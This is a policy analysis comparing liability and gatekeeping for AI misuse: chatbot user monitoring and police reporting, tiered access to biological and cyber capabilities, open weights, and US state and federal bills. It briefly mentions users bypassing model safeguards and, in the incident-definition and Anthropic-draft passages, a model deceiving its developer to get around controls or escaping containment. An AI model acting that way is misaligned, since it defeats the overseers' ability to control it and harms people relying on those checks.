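Under the new American policy, DNA suppliers will keep records for eight years, although nearly all of their customers are honest. Controls on AI could affect far more people, because hundreds of millions use chatbots and many discuss their health, work and families. Supporters of both liability and gatekeeping can argue that their approach spares these people, but each argument is true of only some rules. Supporters of liability can point out that courts act only after somebody has done harm, and supporters of gatekeeping that it binds only a few suppliers.

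### From an email address to a police report

User surveillance takes five main forms:

- An identity check establishes who a customer is, using anything from a working email address to a passport.
- Automated scanning runs software over what users type and what the model answers.
- In human review, an employee or contractor reads conversations, usually because software has flagged them.
- Retained records are the account details, conversations and flags that a company keeps afterwards.
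- A report to the police passes some of this information to the state.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company watches for violence in ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and flags conversations, using tools from blocklists to AI models that reason about the text. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

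Scanning covers every user and usually has no consequences for them, but the few who are reported to the police can have officers come to their door even if they are innocent. Even a good scanner mostly flags harmless people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people. If reviewers then recognise every flagged planner and clear 99 percent of the others, the police will receive about 1,090 reports, about 1,000 of them on people who were planning no violence.

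### Who is observed, and when

| Instrument | Who is observed | What is recorded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering training data** | No users | Nothing | Never |
| **Restricting pathogen data** | Researchers who want the data | Identity, downloads and, at the upper levels, how they type | Before access and during use |
| **Licence for large training runs** | A few dozen developers | Computing used, test results, security | Before and during training |
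| **Export controls on chips** | Chip buyers and large cloud customers | Ownership, location, intended use | Before sale, with some later visits |
| **Cloud customer checks** | Anyone renting computing power | Identity, payment details, internet addresses | When the account opens, then kept |
| **Hosted access to a model** | Every user | Account details, requests, answers | From sign-up onward |
| **Verified access to a dangerous ability** | Users who apply for it | Identity, employer, purpose, later use | Before access and during use |
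| **Open-weight release** | At most, people who download | Perhaps an account or internet address | At download |
| **Laboratory registration** | Staff who handle pathogens | Background checks, stocks of samples | Before access and during work |
| **DNA screening** | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Identity, flagged orders | At each order, then kept |
| **Compulsory insurance** | Developers, and users mostly through summaries | Safety tests, incidents | Before cover starts and at renewal |
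| **Suit against a developer** | Potentially every user of a hosted model | Conversations, flags, staff decisions | Kept before harm, examined after |
| **Prosecution of a misuser** | The suspect, and users who were never suspects | Conversations, account details | Kept before arrest, examined after |

Rules on training data and large training runs involve collecting little or no information about the people who later use a model. A company that hosts a model can keep records on every user, whether the law intervenes before harm or after it.

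### Does liability spare users?

The argument that liability requires less information about users than gatekeeping has three premises: liability applies only after harm occurs, a court can then act without records from before the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to monitor its users.

The first premise is true of damages but less true of criminal law, which also punishes attempts. Police can arrest a plotter before an attack only if somebody has noticed the plot.

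The second premise is the weakest. A court needs evidence about the misuser from before anyone knew who that would be, so a company that wants to have this evidence must keep records on every user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a British man who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The sentencing judge could examine their exchanges and found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook also argues that when a user is anonymous and their intent is unknown, it may be unclear who is responsible for a crime that an AI agent arranges. One of Krook's remedies, making it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, would be hard to enforce without a record of what the user typed.

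Liability also depends on how long a company keeps its records. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack. If the company had deleted every conversation after 30 days, lawyers could not have read what she wrote on that account. Shorter retention protects honest users, but it also makes suits less likely to succeed, which weakens the deterrent effect of damages.

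A lawsuit can force a company to keep records about users who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, handling copyright claims by newspapers and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order applied until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This was a copyright case, but a lawsuit over an attack could lead to a similar order.

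Records can also become public. A U.S. judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, except for some material, mainly conversations about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, chatbot conversations could have less legal protection than email.

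### When a developer has reason to look

The legal rule determines whether the threat of a lawsuit makes a developer monitor its users. If the developer is liable for dangers it should have known about, monitoring is part of taking care, and records help prove that it did. If it is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it is legally safer if it doesn't monitor them.

American courts created the second incentive for online services in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service, because the company had not reviewed it and had no reason to know of it. Four years later a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, largely because it screened what its users posted. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that screening would not expose services to this liability.

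The cases over chatbot violence raise the same issue. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the gunman's plan. A company that scans less can make that defence more easily. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on what OpenAI did find. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports their allegation that software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also say that a safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled the team.

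Under strict liability, a developer would not need records to show that it had been careful, because care is not a defence. It might therefore keep fewer records than under a negligence rule. It would still have reason to monitor users wherever monitoring saved it more in damages than it cost, and victims would still need evidence linking the model to the attack.

### Did lawsuits change what OpenAI reports?

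OpenAI now reports dangerous users more readily than it did in 2025, but the timing makes it hard to attribute this change to the lawsuits over the shooting. On 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had begun revising its criteria several months earlier. Applying the older criteria, staff had not found credible and imminent planning in the shooter's conversations. The revised criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary said that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police, and promised better detection of banned users who return under a new account.

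Seven of the American suits followed in April. The letter was a response to more immediate pressure. Ministers had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and the justice minister had said the government would regulate if the company did not change (Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026). Older lawsuits may still have had some influence. Chatbot makers have faced a stream of cases over crimes and other harms since 2024, according to Claims Journal. The broadcaster NPR counted more than 30 suits before the new Tumbler Ridge complaints in September (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

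Legal risk can also discourage monitoring. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI usually makes 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Some staff wanted more, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action over human review of chats by outside companies, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer can therefore be sued both for failing to act on a conversation and for letting somebody read it. The evidence from 2026 that lawsuits depend on earlier records is much stronger than the evidence that they cause more monitoring.

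A direct legal duty can produce far more reports. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, though it does not require them to search. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The comparison with violence is imperfect because software can match known images, whereas judging whether someone means a threat takes interpretation. But OpenAI's reports show that a company may search even when finding something obliges it to act.

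Police also request records on their own initiative. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 209 of them. It received 794 requests in the next six months, though growth in the number of users could explain part of the rise. Under its January policy, OpenAI (2026) gives governments such data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The policy does not limit how many records exist.

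CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that companies decide for themselves when to report and are not publicly accountable for their mistakes. Geist favors more transparency rather than wider reporting to the police. That seems the better first step, because published figures on flags, referrals and false alarms would show whether lowering the reporting threshold leads police to dangerous people or mainly to harmless ones.

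### Does gatekeeping spare users?

The argument for gatekeeping is that it binds only a few suppliers, and that rules for suppliers leave users alone. Both claims hold when a developer excludes data from training, because the developer does not need to know who is asking about something the model never learned. Both claims also hold reasonably well for a licence to train, as long as training stays so expensive that only a few companies need one.

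The second step fails when legitimate users need the dangerous ability. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses escape immunity, and security teams need to find software flaws, so somebody has to decide which applicants are genuine. The step also fails for restrictions on weights, even if nobody needs special permission. People who cannot download a model use it on the developer's computers instead, so a rule that formally binds only the developer also lets it record all of those users.

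Restricting data at its source has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed scheme for pathogen data, providers could watch for unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or large downloads in the week before a researcher leaves a job. They could also plant fake records that an honest researcher would have no reason to open. Software can spot unusual downloads without reading anybody's work, so this is less intrusive than scanning conversations. Recognising people by how they type is more intrusive and requires tracking each user for months.

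### Vetting users of biological models

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes matching the checks on a user to the danger of the model and the kind of access.

| Risk level | Example of a model | Checks before downloading the whole model | Checks before using a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
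| **2** | Learns from many kinds of protein or gene sequence, without laboratory validation | Email or phone, and a link to a suitable institution or group | None |
| **3** | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, plus firmer proof of identity and evidence of scientific work | Email or phone, and a link to a suitable institution or group |
| **4** | Learns from the genomes of dangerous pathogens and new laboratory results | The same as level 3, plus proof of a specific project | Firmer proof of identity and evidence of scientific work |

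To verify identity more firmly, the provider could hold a video call or inspect an official document. Evidence of scientific work might include publications or conference attendance. At the highest level, the provider would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Even these checks are lighter than the ones DNA companies run on their most dangerous orders, because a model supplies only information.

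A hosted version requires fewer checks at the start because the provider can watch how people use it. Even counting a user's requests can reveal unusual activity, and software could flag requests such as one for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. The provider can log the flag, question the user or refuse to answer. A few people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested a link to law enforcement where warranted. Hosting therefore replaces part of the identity check with surveillance. This helps a scientist who has no well-known employer, but gives the provider a record of research ideas that the scientist may want to keep private.

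Some developers already vary access in this way, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but offers the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

Vetting can be unfair even when the provider acts in good faith. Carter and Butchello warn that common signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over people at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They suggest flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check. Human review costs money that small laboratories may lack. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees reward scientists for publishing code and weights but would mostly give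 no credit for a managed release. Many scientists would therefore take on extra work that could hurt their careers, unless funders paid for shared platforms or required scientists to use one.

### Verified access to hacking skills

OpenAI and Anthropic use a similar approach for computer security. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal, so the content alone is often not enough to decide whether the model should help. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for whole teams. Automated monitoring continues after approval. In April Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work, such as testing a client's network, might otherwise be blocked by its safeguards.

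A developer that verifies its users may still keep records of what they do. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits for customers whose data it does not retain. A hospital that wants the strongest help in finding its own security weaknesses may therefore have to let the developer keep a record of them, which would be valuable to a thief.

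An identity check is also weak against a trusted insider or a stolen account. Bruce Ivins would have passed most checks on a microbiologist's employer and purpose. Some monitoring after approval is therefore reasonable for the most dangerous abilities, but this does not justify monitoring everyone who uses the same model for everyday writing.

### What a cloud company needs to know

Cloud companies can check who rents computing power without inspecting how customers use it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

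The proposal targeted foreign customers, but a provider would have to ask every customer for some information to learn who is foreign. The export rule of November 2026 is less intrusive, because a provider mostly needs to know about its biggest business customers.

Neither rule would detect a misuser who rents a single server. To find one, a cloud company would have to inspect small customers' programs and data, which would invade their privacy much more than an identity check.

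### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers can learn a good deal about how people use a model without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and another check looks for private information before analysts see the results.

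This still involves automated scanning, and a model may miss a detail that identifies someone. But a regulator or an insurer could learn from the results that, for example, attempts to get past biology safeguards had doubled, without learning who made them. The results are much less useful for finding a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects an individual's privacy also hides a person whose requests resemble nobody else's. Developers can relax such limits for safety investigations, but users lose more privacy as the results identify dangerous people more precisely.

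### Why open weights escape monitoring

All the monitoring of conversations described so far requires that requests pass through the developer's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, they don't. For this reason, Carter and Butchello would leave only models at the lowest risk level fully open to everyone.

The website that hosts a model's weights may record who downloads them. These records identify very few misusers, because thousands of people may download a popular model for ordinary reasons and anyone can copy it from someone else. If the user rents a server, the cloud company knows who pays but usually doesn't know what the model answers.

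Restricting weights also takes this privacy away from honest users such as hospitals. Liability can have the same effect indirectly. A court cannot make a developer monitor copies it does not control, but large damages could persuade the developer to stop publishing weights and host its next model instead. Its users would then leave records they do not leave now.

For copies already in circulation, investigators have to look for traces outside the model, such as a DNA order, a chemical purchase or a warning from someone who knows the attacker.

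## Whether liability and gatekeeping should be combined

Nearly everyone in this debate wants both liability and gatekeeping. They disagree about which to rely on more, and about whether a developer that has met every requirement should still have to pay if its model causes harm.

### Four positions

Weil would rely mainly on liability and use other rules to fill its gaps. He argues that a government can measure and tax a company's carbon emissions, but can't easily measure how much risk one decision at an AI company adds. Harm from AI, however, should be easier to trace to its source than harm from emissions, so a court could make the company pay afterwards, when it is known how the system failed. Weil accepts that rules can make companies adopt known precautions, but he expects strict liability to do that too, and also to reward companies for finding new ones.

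Weil admits that liability leaves several gaps. A developer may be unable to keep a foreign government's hackers away from its weights, however much it would owe after a theft, so he sees a case for security rules and government help. Foreign courts might not enforce an American judgment, and a treaty to make them do so may not be feasible. Open-weight release may also need direct regulation, because liability might not cover its indirect harms. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its Llama model, but not if Chinese developers learned from Llama and OpenAI responded by rushing out a model that did harm.

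van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. In their view tort law should fill the gap until Congress acts, then play a supporting role. One of their reasons is that liability works through each company's own estimate of its risk. The companies that release models most eagerly will tend to be those that think their models safest, rightly or wrongly, and a rule that binds everyone does not depend on that belief. Liability can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, because its test results might later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

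Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits even under a good regulator, since companies can lobby one agency more easily than the courts of 50 states. Weil wants legislation to settle the liability rules early instead of leaving them to judges. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should estimate the risk, and when. For catastrophic misuse, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument, because Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses requires a smaller incident to happen first, and an attack may come without one.

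A third group would regulate harmful uses of models but not the models themselves. In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that California's SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. On this view, a hospital's diagnostic tool needs medical rules and a bank's lending tool needs financial ones, but the model underneath both needs none. This approach would burden researchers and publishers of open weights much less. It works when the user is an organization that will follow the rules, such as a hospital or bank. But someone planning mass murder is already breaking the law, so for catastrophic misuse this approach mostly relies on criminal law and controls on other things the attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA.

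Others prefer contracts and private standards. A large customer can demand proof of testing before it signs a contract, and an industry body can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers because AI changes faster than legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that volunteer, who in return would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

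Contracts bind only the people who sign them. The families in the railway station case never signed one, and the killer would ignore the one he signed. Private standards reach further, partly because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a standard that also shields developers from lawsuits loses some of that force.

### What each adds to the other

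Shavell's model gives the clearest argument for using both. A developer that must meet a standard and also faces lawsuits will take the greater of the care the standard requires (s) and the care liability alone would induce (x_L), which is max(s, x_L). Liability can then induce extra care from dangerous developers without imposing it on safe ones, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability.

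The example with two developers shows how much this is worth. As before, an accident would cause $1 billion of harm if the developer is the safer kind and $49 billion if it is the more dangerous kind, and each has $25 billion. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Best standard | Care, safer developer | Care, more dangerous developer | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard alone** | 49 | 49 | 49 | 99 |
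| **Both, 64 percent chance of suit** | 9 | 9 | 39 | 90.25 |
| **Both, 36 percent chance of suit** | 49 | 49 | 49 | 99 |
| **A separate standard for each developer** | 9 and 69 | 9 | 69 | 79 |

With a 64 percent chance of suit, adding a standard of 9 to liability corrects the safer developer's small shortfall in care and lowers the average cost slightly, from 90.5 to 90.25. With a 36 percent chance, liability induces too little care for the regulator to lower the standard, so it stays at 49 and liability adds nothing. The best design switches from the high standard alone to liability with a low standard when the chance of suit reaches about 45 percent.

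Shavell finds the same pattern in his example, where the best standard used alone requires $86.12 of care. If parties have $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70 and binds only the few who would do less than about $13,000 of harm. If they have $70,000 and the chance is 65 percent, it falls to $76. If they have $60,000 and the chance is 50 percent, it returns to $86.12 and liability makes no difference.

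Like liability alone, the cheaper combination leaves the more dangerous developer with a 0.25 percent chance of an accident, compared with 0.20 percent under the standard of 49. This problem grows with the harm that developer's accident would do. If the harm were $1 trillion, the best common standard would be about 223, but liability could still induce no more than 49 because the developer's assets are limited. For harm on that scale, the regulator should set the standard as if liability did not exist.

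As the last row of the table shows, a regulator that could tell the two developers apart would cut the average cost by 20, compared with 8.75 from adding liability to a common standard. Inspectors who know each company's models may therefore be more useful than a new right to sue.

Liability also adds less when the regulator knows of a danger that developers underestimate. Shavell changes his example so that part of the harm is visible only to the regulator. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the parties estimate the hidden part correctly. The best standard is $81 if the hidden part is twice what they think, and zero if there is no hidden part.

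Combining liability and gatekeeping is more attractive in practice than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, the economic model treats care as a single amount, but a developer takes many separate precautions. A strict rule on guarding weights does not improve the filter on a hosted model, while the threat of damages might lead the developer to improve it. Second, the legal standard is uncertain because no court has decided what care a developer owes. In 1990 the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed that when injurers cannot tell what a court will call negligent, some take too little care and others too much. A regulatory minimum can partly correct this, and may work best if set below the ideal level of care, since liability leads developers to take some of the remaining care.

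### Broken rules, kept rules and shields

American courts already link the two approaches. If a defendant breaks a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, a court will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Suppose a statute required the developer in the railway station case to test its safeguards against biological misuse, and the developer skipped the tests. The families would no longer have to argue about what a careful developer does. They would still have to prove that the tests would have led to a safeguard that stopped this attacker, which was already the hardest part of their case.

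Requiring every developer to test for dangerous abilities and keep the results can also correct a side effect of liability, which is that developers may protect themselves by choosing not to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could also count investigating a risk as evidence of care. Lawsuits help the regulator deter violations, particularly those it cannot easily detect, because a developer that hides one risks paying damages as well as a fine.

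In a lawsuit, breaking the rules hurts a developer more than following them helps. By default, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the developer should have done more. Developers would prefer a complete defence. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, proposed giving one to developers that had published safety plans and reports, covering mass-casualty harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

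The two-developer example shows the harm such a shield could do. If compliance blocks every claim in the combination with a standard of 9 and a 64 percent chance of suit, the more dangerous developer has no reason to spend more than 9. Its chance of an accident rises from 0.25 to 1 percent, and the average total cost rises from 90.25 to 259. If the standard were 49, the same shield would change nothing, because liability was not adding any care. A legislature can therefore safely grant a full shield only where the standard is strict enough to work by itself. A duty to publish a plan is not nearly strict enough, since the developer writes the plan.

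van der Merwe and colleagues raise a further objection. A developer with a shield has little reason to go beyond the rules, so safety practice could freeze at whatever the regulator knew when it wrote them. They leave open whether a well-designed conditional shield might be worthwhile, but reject a broad and unconditional one like Section 230. One compromise would be a shield that lapses once the developer learns that a safeguard is failing, though that could give it a reason to avoid finding out.

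### The state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over the bill, several later state bills focused more on transparency than on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has since passed SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three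 states built their laws around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published plans in other countries too.

The California and New York laws don't require a developer to get permission to train or release a model, so they aren't gatekeeping in the strict sense. Their fines are also tiny for a company with billions of dollars. The laws may have more effect through the evidence they create for lawsuits. A developer that promised a safeguard in its plan and then left it out would struggle to convince a jury that it was unreasonable to expect the safeguard.

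The definition of an incident also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual death, injury or loss. Such a definition could alert officials to failures before anyone is hurt, when there is not yet a victim who could sue. However, the draft's definition left out one case that the state laws cover, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

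### The federal proposals

That June draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it without him. Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October, but none of these proposals is law.

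| | Gate | Liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | None, but large developers must publish and follow a safety plan | Fines that only the attorney general can seek | Overrides city and county rules on the same risks |
| **RAISE Act (New York)** | None, but similar duties to California's | Larger fines for repeated violations | Is itself a state law |
| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | Independent verifiers, no binding federal safety standards, and a government power to block dangerous models | Left to Trahan's separate CLAIM Act draft | Keeps stronger state laws |
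| **MONITOR Act** | Federal approval before release, with independent verifiers | No new right to sue among its main terms | Keeps stronger state laws |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government testing before internal or outside use, federal safety standards and a power to block release | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Keeps stronger state laws |
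| **Anthropic's draft** | Evaluators who certify themselves, and a court order before the government can block a model | Stops state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

SAFE comes closest to truly combining liability and gatekeeping. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties for violations, an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and freedom for states to go further. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft's liability rule fits malfunctions better than attacks, so it in effect relies on gatekeeping to stop attackers, which is sensible if gatekeeping works. But if an attacker defeats safeguards that passed the government's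 tests, victims would have to rely on ordinary state tort law, and the developer would point to the passed tests as evidence of care.

MONITOR has the strictest gate on release. Hashim and colleagues say it would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three December bills. In the July text of *The Frontier Act*, licensed verifiers assess whether the largest developers' safety plans, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. This allows different companies to meet different standards, which the two-developer example supports, but leaves much to the verifier's judgment.

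### Who does the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a blueprint that combines testing before release with liability for severe harm and offers no blanket safe harbour. It warned that the testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. It also found that the blueprint stated the liability rule as a single principle, even though the consequences for breaching all the other duties would come from that rule.

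Private verifiers could still bring in expertise that the government cannot hire, but developers may choose the most lenient ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes this objection to Anthropic's draft, which sets no standards for evaluators. He predicts competition to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). One remedy is to license verifiers, as the July FRONTIER text does. Freedman would hold them accountable for real-world outcomes, but a small auditing firm could pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it would be as judgment-proof as a small developer.

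Some testing may happen without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Who has to go to court

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Stan reports that a Senate draft under negotiation in September would instead let the government block a model judged unsafe, after which the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

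This difference determines whom a slow court harms. If a case takes three months, the Senate approach could keep a safe model off the market for that long, while Anthropic's could leave a dangerous one in use unless the judge issued a temporary order. Leaving a dangerous model in use is much worse if it is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. Still, developers have reason to want a judge involved after Commerce forced two of Anthropic's models out of public access in June. A short emergency block followed by quick court review would address much of that concern without letting a dangerous model spread before the ruling.

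Hashim considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, though he approves of its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

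### What happens to state law

A federal law can override state safety statutes without barring lawsuits. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the June draft, explains that the draft would have preserved common-law claims and state laws on the deployment and use of AI. But overriding a state safety statute can weaken those claims, because plaintiffs can no longer cite a breach of it as evidence of negligence and would need a federal standard to replace it.

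A federal override of state law does the most damage when the federal law sets no standards of its own. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping override made it harmful on balance as written. Anthropic's draft has a similar problem. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once state laws were overridden.

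The case for an override is that developers sell the same model everywhere, and one national rule is easier to follow than several state ones. That argument is weaker while the state laws are as similar as these are, but it would gain strength if states began to set conflicting tests for release. The three December proposals keep stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

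Another reason not to displace state law too early is that most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models by three to seven months, they could match today's best closed models well before the other measures start. Until then, victims would depend on state courts.
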